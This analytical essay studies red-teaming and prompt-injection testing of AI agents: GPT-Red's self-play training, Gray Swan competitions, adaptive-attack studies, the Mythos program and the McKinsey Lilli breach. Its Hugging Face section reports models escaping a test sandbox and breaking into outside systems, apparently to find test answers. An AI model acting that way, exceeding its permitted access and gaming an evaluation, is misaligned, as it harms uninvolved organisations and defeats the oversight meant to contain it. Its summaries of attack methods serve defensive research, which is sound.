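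Prompt injection vulnerabilities seem extremely plentiful if each wording counts as a separate one, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked email. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that training on a limited collection of attacks can teach a model to resist its patterns while leaving the model open to attackers who adapt. OpenAI trained its newer model on a much larger and more varied supply of attacks, but the paper still describes robustness as "far from solved".

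There may be far fewer kinds of attack to find. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that an early version of its automated attacker discovered a new class of prompt injection. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers trick chatbots into sharing how to make cocaine* covers a paper by an outside group on what appears to be the same class. The two groups seem to have found it independently, though one may have known of the other's work. If the discovery was independent, there may be only a few new kinds that are easy to find at any time, and an attacker could well have found this one too. However, a single match is weak evidence, and it doesn't account for kinds that only one group found.

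Fixing a whole kind of attack also takes away more of attackers' options than blocking a single wording. OpenAI says its newer models resist this class far better than older ones, although some attempts still succeed. Finding a new kind of attack on the office agent is therefore probably more valuable than finding another rewording of an old one.

### McKinsey's internal AI platform

In early 2026 CodeWall used its agent to attack Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform. Price told The Stack, a technology news site, that the agent broke in within two hours, using $20 in AI model fees. The agent picked the target itself after Price asked for prominent organisations that publish rules for reporting security flaws. CodeWall said the breach exposed more than 46 million chat messages and 728,000 files.

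McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the flaw and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. According to ig.technology, McKinsey also said the underlying files were stored separately and were never at risk.

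The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. BeyondMachines' *Autonomous Agent Exploits SQL Injection in McKinsey AI Platform Lilli* reports that independent analysts noticed that CodeWall's account lacked screenshots or other proof. They were unsure whether its figures counted records the agent had retrieved or only rows in a database. It seems safe to conclude that there was a serious flaw and that McKinsey fixed it quickly. CodeWall's figures are better treated as an upper limit on what the agent could have reached.

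The flaw was a conventional one in the software around the model and did not involve prompt injection. But Lilli's standing instructions were in the same database, and an attacker could have changed them. This might have influenced the answers consultants received, even if the attacker stole nothing.

Price says that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers missed the flaw for more than two years, and that a widely used scanner also missed it. If that is true, the case supports attacking first and suggests that the kind of attack matters as much as the decision to test. The flaw took two hours and $20 to exploit, so any criminal with a similar agent could probably have found it. Repairing it therefore seems likely to have closed a way in for attackers, though nobody knows whether any were looking for one.

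However, McKinsey did not commission the attack. Price argues that the firm's published disclosure policy amounts to explicit authorisation, and says that McKinsey's staff checked CodeWall's blog post and agreed on a publication date. Other companies might read their policies differently. The case was also good publicity for CodeWall, which launched officially in October. SC Media UK reports that CodeWall's agents had also exposed data at Boston Consulting Group and Bain, and that both consulting firms quickly dealt with the flaws.

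### Project Glasswing

Anthropic applied the idea of attacking your own systems first on a much larger scale. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model for computer security work, but did not release it to the public. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic gave access only to a few major technology companies, through Project Glasswing. The companies could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

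Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the review, Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at turning a known flaw into a working attack, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model had improved the discovery of flaws. The number of CVE entries jumped during Project Glasswing, but so did spending on the search, and older models might also have found many of the flaws with the same budget.

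The case for attacking your own system first depends mainly on finding flaws, so this uncertainty matters. Getting better at building attacks still helps defenders, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. It helps attackers at least as much, because they can exploit public flaws that many users have not yet fixed.

*The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026) gives some reason to think that older models could have done much of the searching. One of the flaws that Mythos found had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, in code that Provos wrote. He then found it again with three other models, including one whose weights anyone can download. Because Anthropic had already discovered the flaw, this is weaker evidence than a search by someone who did not know it was there. Still, it suggests that restricting a model gives defenders only a short head start.

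Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how hard it is to judge what a search has missed. Its lead developer said in May that Mythos had found one minor bug and raised several false alarms. In a discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a commenter says that the security company AISLE found six more flaws after the Mythos search, each with a CVE entry. Another commenter calls the comparison misleading, because AISLE had apparently been scanning curl for months and Mythos had only one attempt. Even so, the later finds mean that one search by a very capable model missed flaws in a small, well-maintained program.

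Provos concludes that defenders should stop trying to win by finding flaws faster. He recommends controls that limit what an attacker can do with any flaw, such as blocking unapproved outgoing connections from a company's servers. In his analysis of published breaches, three such controls would have hindered about 65% of the incidents. His advice is probably right when flaws are so dense that each repair achieves little. It is weaker as an objection to testing before launch, because someone still has to attack the controls to find out whether they work.

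### False alarms and leaked findings

Attacking first costs money and can cause harm. The most routine expense is checking findings that turn out to be wrong. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of the flaws AI models found in the security company Palo Alto Networks' products were false alarms. The rate fell as the company trained the model on the systems it was searching. The testing company XBOW found that Mythos sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

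If 30% of reports are false, a search that produces 1,000 reports will produce 300 false ones. If each takes two hours to rule out, skilled staff will spend 600 hours on them without repairing a real flaw. A small firm could easily spend its whole security budget this way. The problem is smaller for the office agent if testers count only attacks with a visible result.

A list of working attacks would also help an attacker who obtained it. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Research on Red Teaming Methods* reports that OpenAI's researchers have acknowledged that red teaming can create security risks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that outsiders cannot use its capabilities.

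A leaked test report is probably more dangerous if it describes prompt injection than if it describes an ordinary software bug. A bug report loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the fix, but fixes for prompt injection are rarely complete, so a report on it may stay useful for longer. The firm should therefore protect its test reports at least as carefully as the client files they concern.

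### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known harm from a test of this general kind came in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards to find the limits of what they could do. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into other organisations' systems, apparently to look for the test answers.

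This tested how well the models could attack, whereas red teaming the office agent tests how well it resists attack. The incident is still relevant because companies increasingly use capable AI agents as the attackers in both kinds of test.

The main victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application owned by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. In a July update, OpenAI reported that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI was also a victim, since the agents read 956 secrets stored in its own systems. OpenAI says its customers'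 data were not affected.

Hugging Face and the other outside victims had not agreed to take part in the test. A company that considers only what it stands to gain or lose is therefore likely to accept more risk in testing than it should.

The incident is also relevant to the claim that detection misses new attacks. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, but only after OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face's production systems. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach, but staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In late May, another team had noticed agents using the internet without permission. In these cases, the problem was noticed but the response was weak.

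OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the company has changed. It is building more isolated test environments with less internet access. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in every test where a model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol can use tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

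Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release. OpenAI is now investing in using its own models to simulate attacks on the barriers around its test environments, so that it can find weaknesses before the next model does.

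## What does a passed test say about an attacker who adapts?

Suppose testers send the office agent 1,000 hostile emails and none works. This is good news for the firm, but it rules out less than most people would expect, even if real attackers are no better than the testers. An adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes the attack until it works, may well be better than the testers.

### What 1,000 failed attacks rule out

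In the simplest case, every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *p* is 0.5%, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 39% for 100 attempts and 92% for 500. An agent that resists 99.5% of attacks would still have an 84% chance of failing at least once in a year if it received one hostile email a day.

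Testers don't know *p* and have to estimate it from their results. If *n* attempts all fail, they can calculate the largest *p* that would still give at least a 5% chance of that result, 5% being the conventional cutoff. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, which is about 0.3% after 1,000 failed attempts.

If *p* were at this limit, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 attempts succeeds, and 1,000 clean attempts cannot rule that out. This is the pessimistic end of the range, not a forecast. If the testers initially considered every value of *p* equally likely, they should now put the chance of a break in the next 1,000 attempts at about 50%. If they had good reason to expect a low rate, they should put it lower.

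Testers who want firmer assurance need to make many more attempts than they expect attackers to make. They would need about 28,000 attempts without a break to lower the upper limit on the chance of a break in 1,000 attempts to 10%. An automated test could make that many attempts, but a few people writing emails by hand could not.

### Why attempts are not independent

Measured success rates for repeated attempts are often well below those the formula gives. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

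The likely reason, as in CAISI's repeated attempts, is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose an attack works half the time on one of an agent's ten tasks and never on the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5%, but even 100 attempts at each task would succeed on only one of the ten tasks. Such differences always pull the result below the formula's value, because (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> is convex in *p*, so its average over easy and hard scenarios is higher than its value at the average *p*.

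Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6%, whereas the formula gives near certainty after 30. Apparently, no attack in the test succeeded in some scenarios.

This is reassuring only if the attacker keeps trying the same sort of thing. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to choose the next attempt, which raises the success rate. Jain, Hartmann and Li measured this in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) by pitting language models against each other. In each of their 21 scenarios, the defender has a job, such as answering support tickets, and the attacker writes part of the text the defender reads. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier answers, but the defender doesn't remember previous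 rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in a total of 945 battles.

In the first round, the attackers won none of their battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they had won 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. (Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures in an earlier abstract.) A test that stopped after one round would have given Opus and GPT-5.4 perfect scores.

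The rise alone does not show that the attackers learned anything. Each model defended in 315 battles, and a success rate of almost 1% per attempt could still produce no successes in 315 first rounds. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed in about 13% of battles, more than the attackers achieved against Opus or GPT-5.4.

A separate experiment gives much better evidence of learning. On three scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's answers with one that could not. Both had 15 attempts per battle. The attacker with memory won 13 of 36 battles, and the one without won none. The sample is small, but such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

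Memory also helped the defender. In another experiment, the attacker won 31 of 54 battles against defenders that started afresh each time, but only 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered earlier rounds. An office agent that handles every email in a new session is in the weaker position, because it may face the hundredth version of an attack with no record of the other 99.

An attacker can only learn from their attempts if they can see the results. Someone who emails a stranger's office agent often gets no answer, and so can't tell a near miss from a complete failure. But an attacker who has bought the same product can practise on it in private and send the real target only the version that works. The target would then receive only one email, so counting failed attempts would give no warning.

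### A different attacker finds different flaws

Testers may also miss a flaw because they think alike. For each defender, Jain and colleagues counted the distinct successful inputs that each attacking model found. The best single attacker found 15 against Opus, 16 against GPT-5.4 and 24 against Gemini, while the three attackers together found 25, 30 and 53. The three together had three times as many battles as a single attacker, so part of the gain comes from extra effort, but a firm that tests with only one attacking model is likely to miss successful inputs that another would find.

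The models' results also varied widely by task, which the overall rates did not show. Opus and GPT-5.4 had similar rates overall, but in a larger follow-up Opus gave away a protected password in 30 of 60 battles, compared with six for GPT-5.4 and three for Gemini. Gemini accepted a forged claim of authority in 26 of 60 battles, while GPT-5.4 did so once and Opus never did. A firm that chose a model by its overall rate could pick the one that does worst on the task the firm cares about.

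One added paragraph of instructions told the defender to trust the original task over later additions. Across six scenarios, it cut successful attacks from 110 of 270 battles to 70. Successful forged-authority attacks fell from 13 of 45 to none, but successful password attacks stayed at 18 of 45. If the testers had retested only the forged-authority attacks, they would have thought the new instructions worked perfectly.

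These experiments have limits. The models had no real tools, most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario had only five battles in the main comparison, and attacking models sometimes refuse to write an attack. The success rate was still rising when the battles ended at round 15, so longer battles could have produced higher rates.

In the hijacking tests described earlier, people found weaknesses that a static test would have missed. Such a test would have recorded only that the model resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI's new attacks also worked outside the office tasks, in the simulated travel, Slack and banking environments. An attacker who is familiar with the model may therefore not need to know much about the particular system that uses it.

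### Twelve defences that had done well in tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) ran the same kind of exercise on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence.

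Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first used the model's internal workings to calculate which changes of wording would help. The second was a language model that they trained by rewarding it for successful attacks. The third repeatedly had a model write variations on the most promising attacks so far. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers they expected to do best.

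| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Further training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Further training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Further training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | Above 90% |
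| Filter | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

Attacks succeeded far less often in static tests. Known attacks worked against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2% on the same set of simulated tasks. The percentages in the table are for attacks that had already gone through many rounds of improvement, so they are not the chance that any one hostile email will work. They also come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

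These attackers had advantages that some real attackers may lack. The automated attack on the filters had access to the filter's confidence in each verdict, which a criminal would rarely have. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave their attackers a great deal of computing power. They argue that a defence is not really secure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break it in a day. That seems right for a bank, but a small firm may never attract an attacker who would spend so much.

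The human contest answers the objection better. The participants had only limited information and feedback, yet produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time. It took hundreds of people to reach 100%, and a typical participant would have done worse alone. But only one attacker needs to discover an attack, and can then share it with others.

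The result for MELON suggests that keeping a defence secret helps a little. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when they knew everything about it, so the defence would have been inadequate either way.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the paper at USENIX Security, an academic conference. They conclude that an experiment can't show that a defence is robust, even if every attack in it fails. Failed attacks are stronger evidence when the testers tried harder, so a test report that gives a success rate without describing the attackers leaves out the information a reader needs most.

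The defences in the paper may still be useful. The researchers think filters are worth having because they block unsophisticated attacks, and most of the prompt injections found on the public web are unsophisticated. All 12 defences are meant either to make the model resist hostile text or to detect it. None of them limits which files an agent can open or where it can send them, so the paper provides little evidence about how well such limits work.

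### Two public competitions

Researchers who try to break a defence may be unusually skilled or share a blind spot. Public competitions bring in a wider range of attackers. Gray Swan has run two large ones. In the first, in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The competition covered agents that use tools, and attacks did not have to stay hidden from the user.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write software, or operate a computer through its screen. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They saw the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging.

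In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of this. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. A successful attack makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The employee in the office example would have no reason to suspect anything until the deadline had passed.

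Participants broke every model, and about 3% of their attempts succeeded (8,648 attacks). The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI thinks such differences can help users choose a model. General ability did not predict security well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but the success rate against Kimi K2 was only 4.8%. The model's family and the way its developer trained it seemed to matter more, and results from the 2025 competition suggested the same.

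The published rates count only successful attacks that were also concealed, so they are lower than they would be in an ordinary test. Attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, and about half of these also met the concealment requirement. For Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter did, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, or four times the published rate. A theft that isn't concealed still does harm, though the victim has a better chance of responding to it.

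The choice between counting attempts and counting scenarios matters even more. Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, or 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 failed at least once in every scenario they faced. The 35% figure is more informative for a firm that wants to know whether a determined attacker could get its agent to do one particular thing.

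Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. New successes should have become rarer if the participants had been using up a small stock of flaws. However, the steady growth does not confirm that prompt injection flaws are dense, because the count removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could reword one good idea and score again. The largest group of near-identical attacks contained 63 successes, all from one person, and worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Fixing the underlying flaw would have stopped all of them, so the number of kinds of attack is probably much smaller than 8,648.

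After the competition, the organisers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models to test for transfer, which is when an attack found against one model also works on another. Attacks transferred mostly in one direction. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

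An attacker who doesn't know which model a firm uses would therefore do best to practise on the strongest one available. Testers can be misled by attacks that were found on weak models, because a strong model will easily resist them. The organisers chose 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed commercial model, and published them for other researchers to use. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that a closed model's good score on the public set is very little evidence that it can resist other attacks.

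One failed replay of an old attack is weak evidence that a repair has worked, because the attack may fail even when nobody has changed the model. Jain and colleagues replayed sequences of inputs from 62 successful battles, and they worked again on the same model in only 67% of trials. On the other models, they worked in 12%.

The competition was easier than a real attack in some respects. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the attack and knew which action to aim for, while an outsider would have to guess what the employee had asked the office agent to do. But each attack had only one turn to work, and a criminal who stood to gain more than the participants, who were competing for shares of $40,000, might try harder. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as the rate in actual use.

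### Has resistance improved?

Developers' own figures suggest that models are getting harder to attack. Anthropic's are the most useful because they show how the attack success rate changes with the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.2 did not include this.

The results for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, depended heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. With the graphical interface, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. A buyer who had read only the coding result would have badly misjudged how the same model would behave in a browser or an email program.

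By July, the figures were much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Gray Swan's test broke Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would need nearly three times as many against Opus 5 to have the same chance of success as against Opus 4.8. The test broke Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2.8% of cases, although the company's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5. The difference is small, but it fits the competition's finding that resistance doesn't simply follow from general ability.

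In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If these scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might do, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2.3% by the 3/*n* rule. They probably aren't, since testers can only include attacks that somebody has thought of. The result also comes from Anthropic's own software, and another company's browser agent built on the same model may lack the same protections.

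The Gray Swan scores also warrant caution because the organisers of the second competition gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models, to help it make them more robust. If a laboratory trains on such attacks and then takes a test from the same firm, part of the improvement may reflect familiarity with that style of attack. The size of this effect is unclear. A new competition, with attackers free to adapt to the newer models, would be a better check.

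The evidence of progress at Google has a similar weakness. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Participants had been able to adapt their attacks to 2.5 Pro, but none of them had attacked 3 Pro. In the separate Gray Swan benchmark that included Opus 4.5, The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% against rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

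The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 varied about ninefold depending on which attacks were used. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. When the organisers replayed attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 2.5% succeeded. In the Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time.

A newer model can also be worse in some respects. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 seemed somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. Longer conversations remained harder than single questions. In child safety tests without a product's standing instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.9% of single harmful requests, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations in which a simulated user pursued a goal over several turns. With the standing instructions from Anthropic's own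 chat service, it did so in 100% of these conversations. These tests covered misuse by the user and don't directly measure resistance to hostile emails, but they are another case in which a single-turn test of the model alone would be misleading.

Even if the success rate is very low, attackers can spread their attempts over many victims, a strategy that tests on one installation tend not to cover. A 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.13% per attempt, if the attempts are independent. At that rate, a firm that received a single hostile email would face little risk. But an attacker who sent one email to each of 10,000 firms with the same agent could expect about 13 successes, and no firm would have seen more than one attempt.

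## Can automated attackers find flaws before human ones do?

Testing every new model with many different attackers who are free to adapt takes a lot of skilled people, and there may not be enough of them. In October 2026, Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, said that fewer people were now both able and willing to attack the most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

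Fredrikson attributes this to the work becoming more technical. When Gray Swan opened its public testing site, Arena, in September 2024, most of the targets were chatbots, and clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended ones within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. To attack an agent, a tester has to set up an environment with tools and outside content, then find a way to get the attack to the agent. The models have also become harder to fool.

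The evidence for a shortage is thin, though. Arena's Discord channel still has about 15,000 members, although Fredrikson says the community would be shrinking without Gray Swan's efforts to keep people interested. Joining a channel is much easier than attacking an agent, and only 464 people took part in Gray Swan's second large competition. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, so training might ease any shortage. Better prizes might also help, and Gray Swan's competition this autumn offered $300,000, compared with $40,000 in the earlier one.

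### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI responded to the shortage by training a model, GPT-Red, to do the attacking. It started with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. GPT-Red and the models it attacked trained at the same time, a method called self-play.

Each round starts with an ordinary task for a defending model, such as searching the web or reading someone's email. The training program picks a place where hostile text could plausibly appear and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, studies the results and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach. The defender then continues its task with the attack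 in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and still finishes the task, so it gains nothing by refusing to do anything.

Wallace and colleagues found that in early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks that worked well. With many defenders that resisted different attacks, it had to look for each one's weaknesses. In one early run against nine models, attacks that GPT-Red had found against one model often failed on others.

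GPT-Red has about as much access to its targets as a well-placed outsider, and in some ways more. It can change one tool result or a few unprotected files, and it usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is about to alter. It can query the defender a limited number of times. It sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, and often also the probability the defender assigned to each piece of its output. An attacker who emailed the invented firm's office agent would see almost none of this, but one who had bought the same product to practise on would see much of it, though likely not the probabilities.

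Training took about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI also reports that its automated search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, which is about 80 years of work for a single chip.

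### GPT-Red against people

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI reused scenarios from Gray Swan's second competition. Wallace and colleagues replaced the participants' attacks with new ones written by models, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. It did much better when it could test its attacks on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* and SiliconANGLE (2026) report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

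This comparison probably makes human attackers look weaker than they are. The 13% seems to be the average success rate of human attacks, not the share of scenarios the participants could break as a group. In the original competition, they broke even the most resistant model in 35% of its scenarios. Some of GPT-Red's lead also comes from practising on the defender, since GPT-5.5 gained a lot from that alone. Still, the result suggests that GPT-Red finds working attacks far more reliably than a typical participant, at least when somebody else has chosen the scenario and the goal.

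Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. The competition could not test for this, because people had designed all of its scenarios.

GPT-Red's special training seems to help mostly with hard targets. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that were new to them, with three runs per attacker. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding working attacks.

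OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, made by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order something worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order.

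GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on before it attacked the real one. A criminal who buys a product and studies it in private prepares in much the same way, so the trial is more realistic than most laboratory tests. But OpenAI could describe the system more accurately than most criminals could, and a trial on one vending machine is little evidence of how often such attacks would work elsewhere.

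Some evidence suggests that GPT-Red can find unfamiliar kinds of attack. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that in September OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that agents in a simulation had copied into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation. If the office agent were vulnerable to such an attack, one hostile email could lead the firm to send hostile emails to its clients. It isn't clear that GPT-Red found this kind of attack before any person did, since outside researchers seem to have matched its earlier discovery of a new class of prompt injection.

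### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model in July. GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time when it attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, a lower rate than against any earlier model in the test. All the human attacks from the competition failed when OpenAI replayed them. IT Brief Australia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the hostile text comes from the user.

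The results were much weaker when Wallace and colleagues made the test attacks less like the training attacks. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also left one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, out of the training, and excluded coding agents entirely. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in its best one.

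So in the worst case, attacks may have succeeded almost half the time. The attacks were unusually strong, and grading errors sometimes make a perfect score impossible, so this is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The tests also covered indirect prompt injections, whereas the 99.95% is for direct ones. Still, a buyer who saw only the 99.95% would probably expect too much of the model against unfamiliar attacks.

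GPT-Red's success rate of under 4% may not hold for other attackers. The test scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, but the model had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker using different methods might succeed more often. However, the test left out the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its products around the model, which Wallace and colleagues say makes the success rate higher than real attackers would achieve. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

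### Counting attacks and covering techniques

Thousands of successful attacks may have very little variety, so the important measure is coverage, the number of different kinds of attack a test has tried. The earlier example of agents that became easier to hijack after training on more attacks comes from a study published in November.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, by running both against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three attack methods that neither had seen. Two of these methods rewrote the attack repeatedly, for up to about 250 attempts per task. At worst, attacks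 succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, compared with 27.5% against the other copy.

The test had only 40 tasks, so the difference is 19 tasks against 11. Zorz adds that the researchers chose these 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so they are a stress test of known weak spots. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, supervised training, in which the model copies examples of good behaviour. They also built an attack tool, PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward for a successful attack that works differently from its earlier ones.

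The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attack methods broke.

| Model and training method | After training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks | After training on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
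| Llama-8B, supervised training | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. For Llama-8B, the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so these comparisons provide little evidence about whether a larger collection gives worse results. The evidence for the surprising result therefore comes mostly from the first row, where a gap of eight tasks out of 40 could arise by chance perhaps one time in ten.

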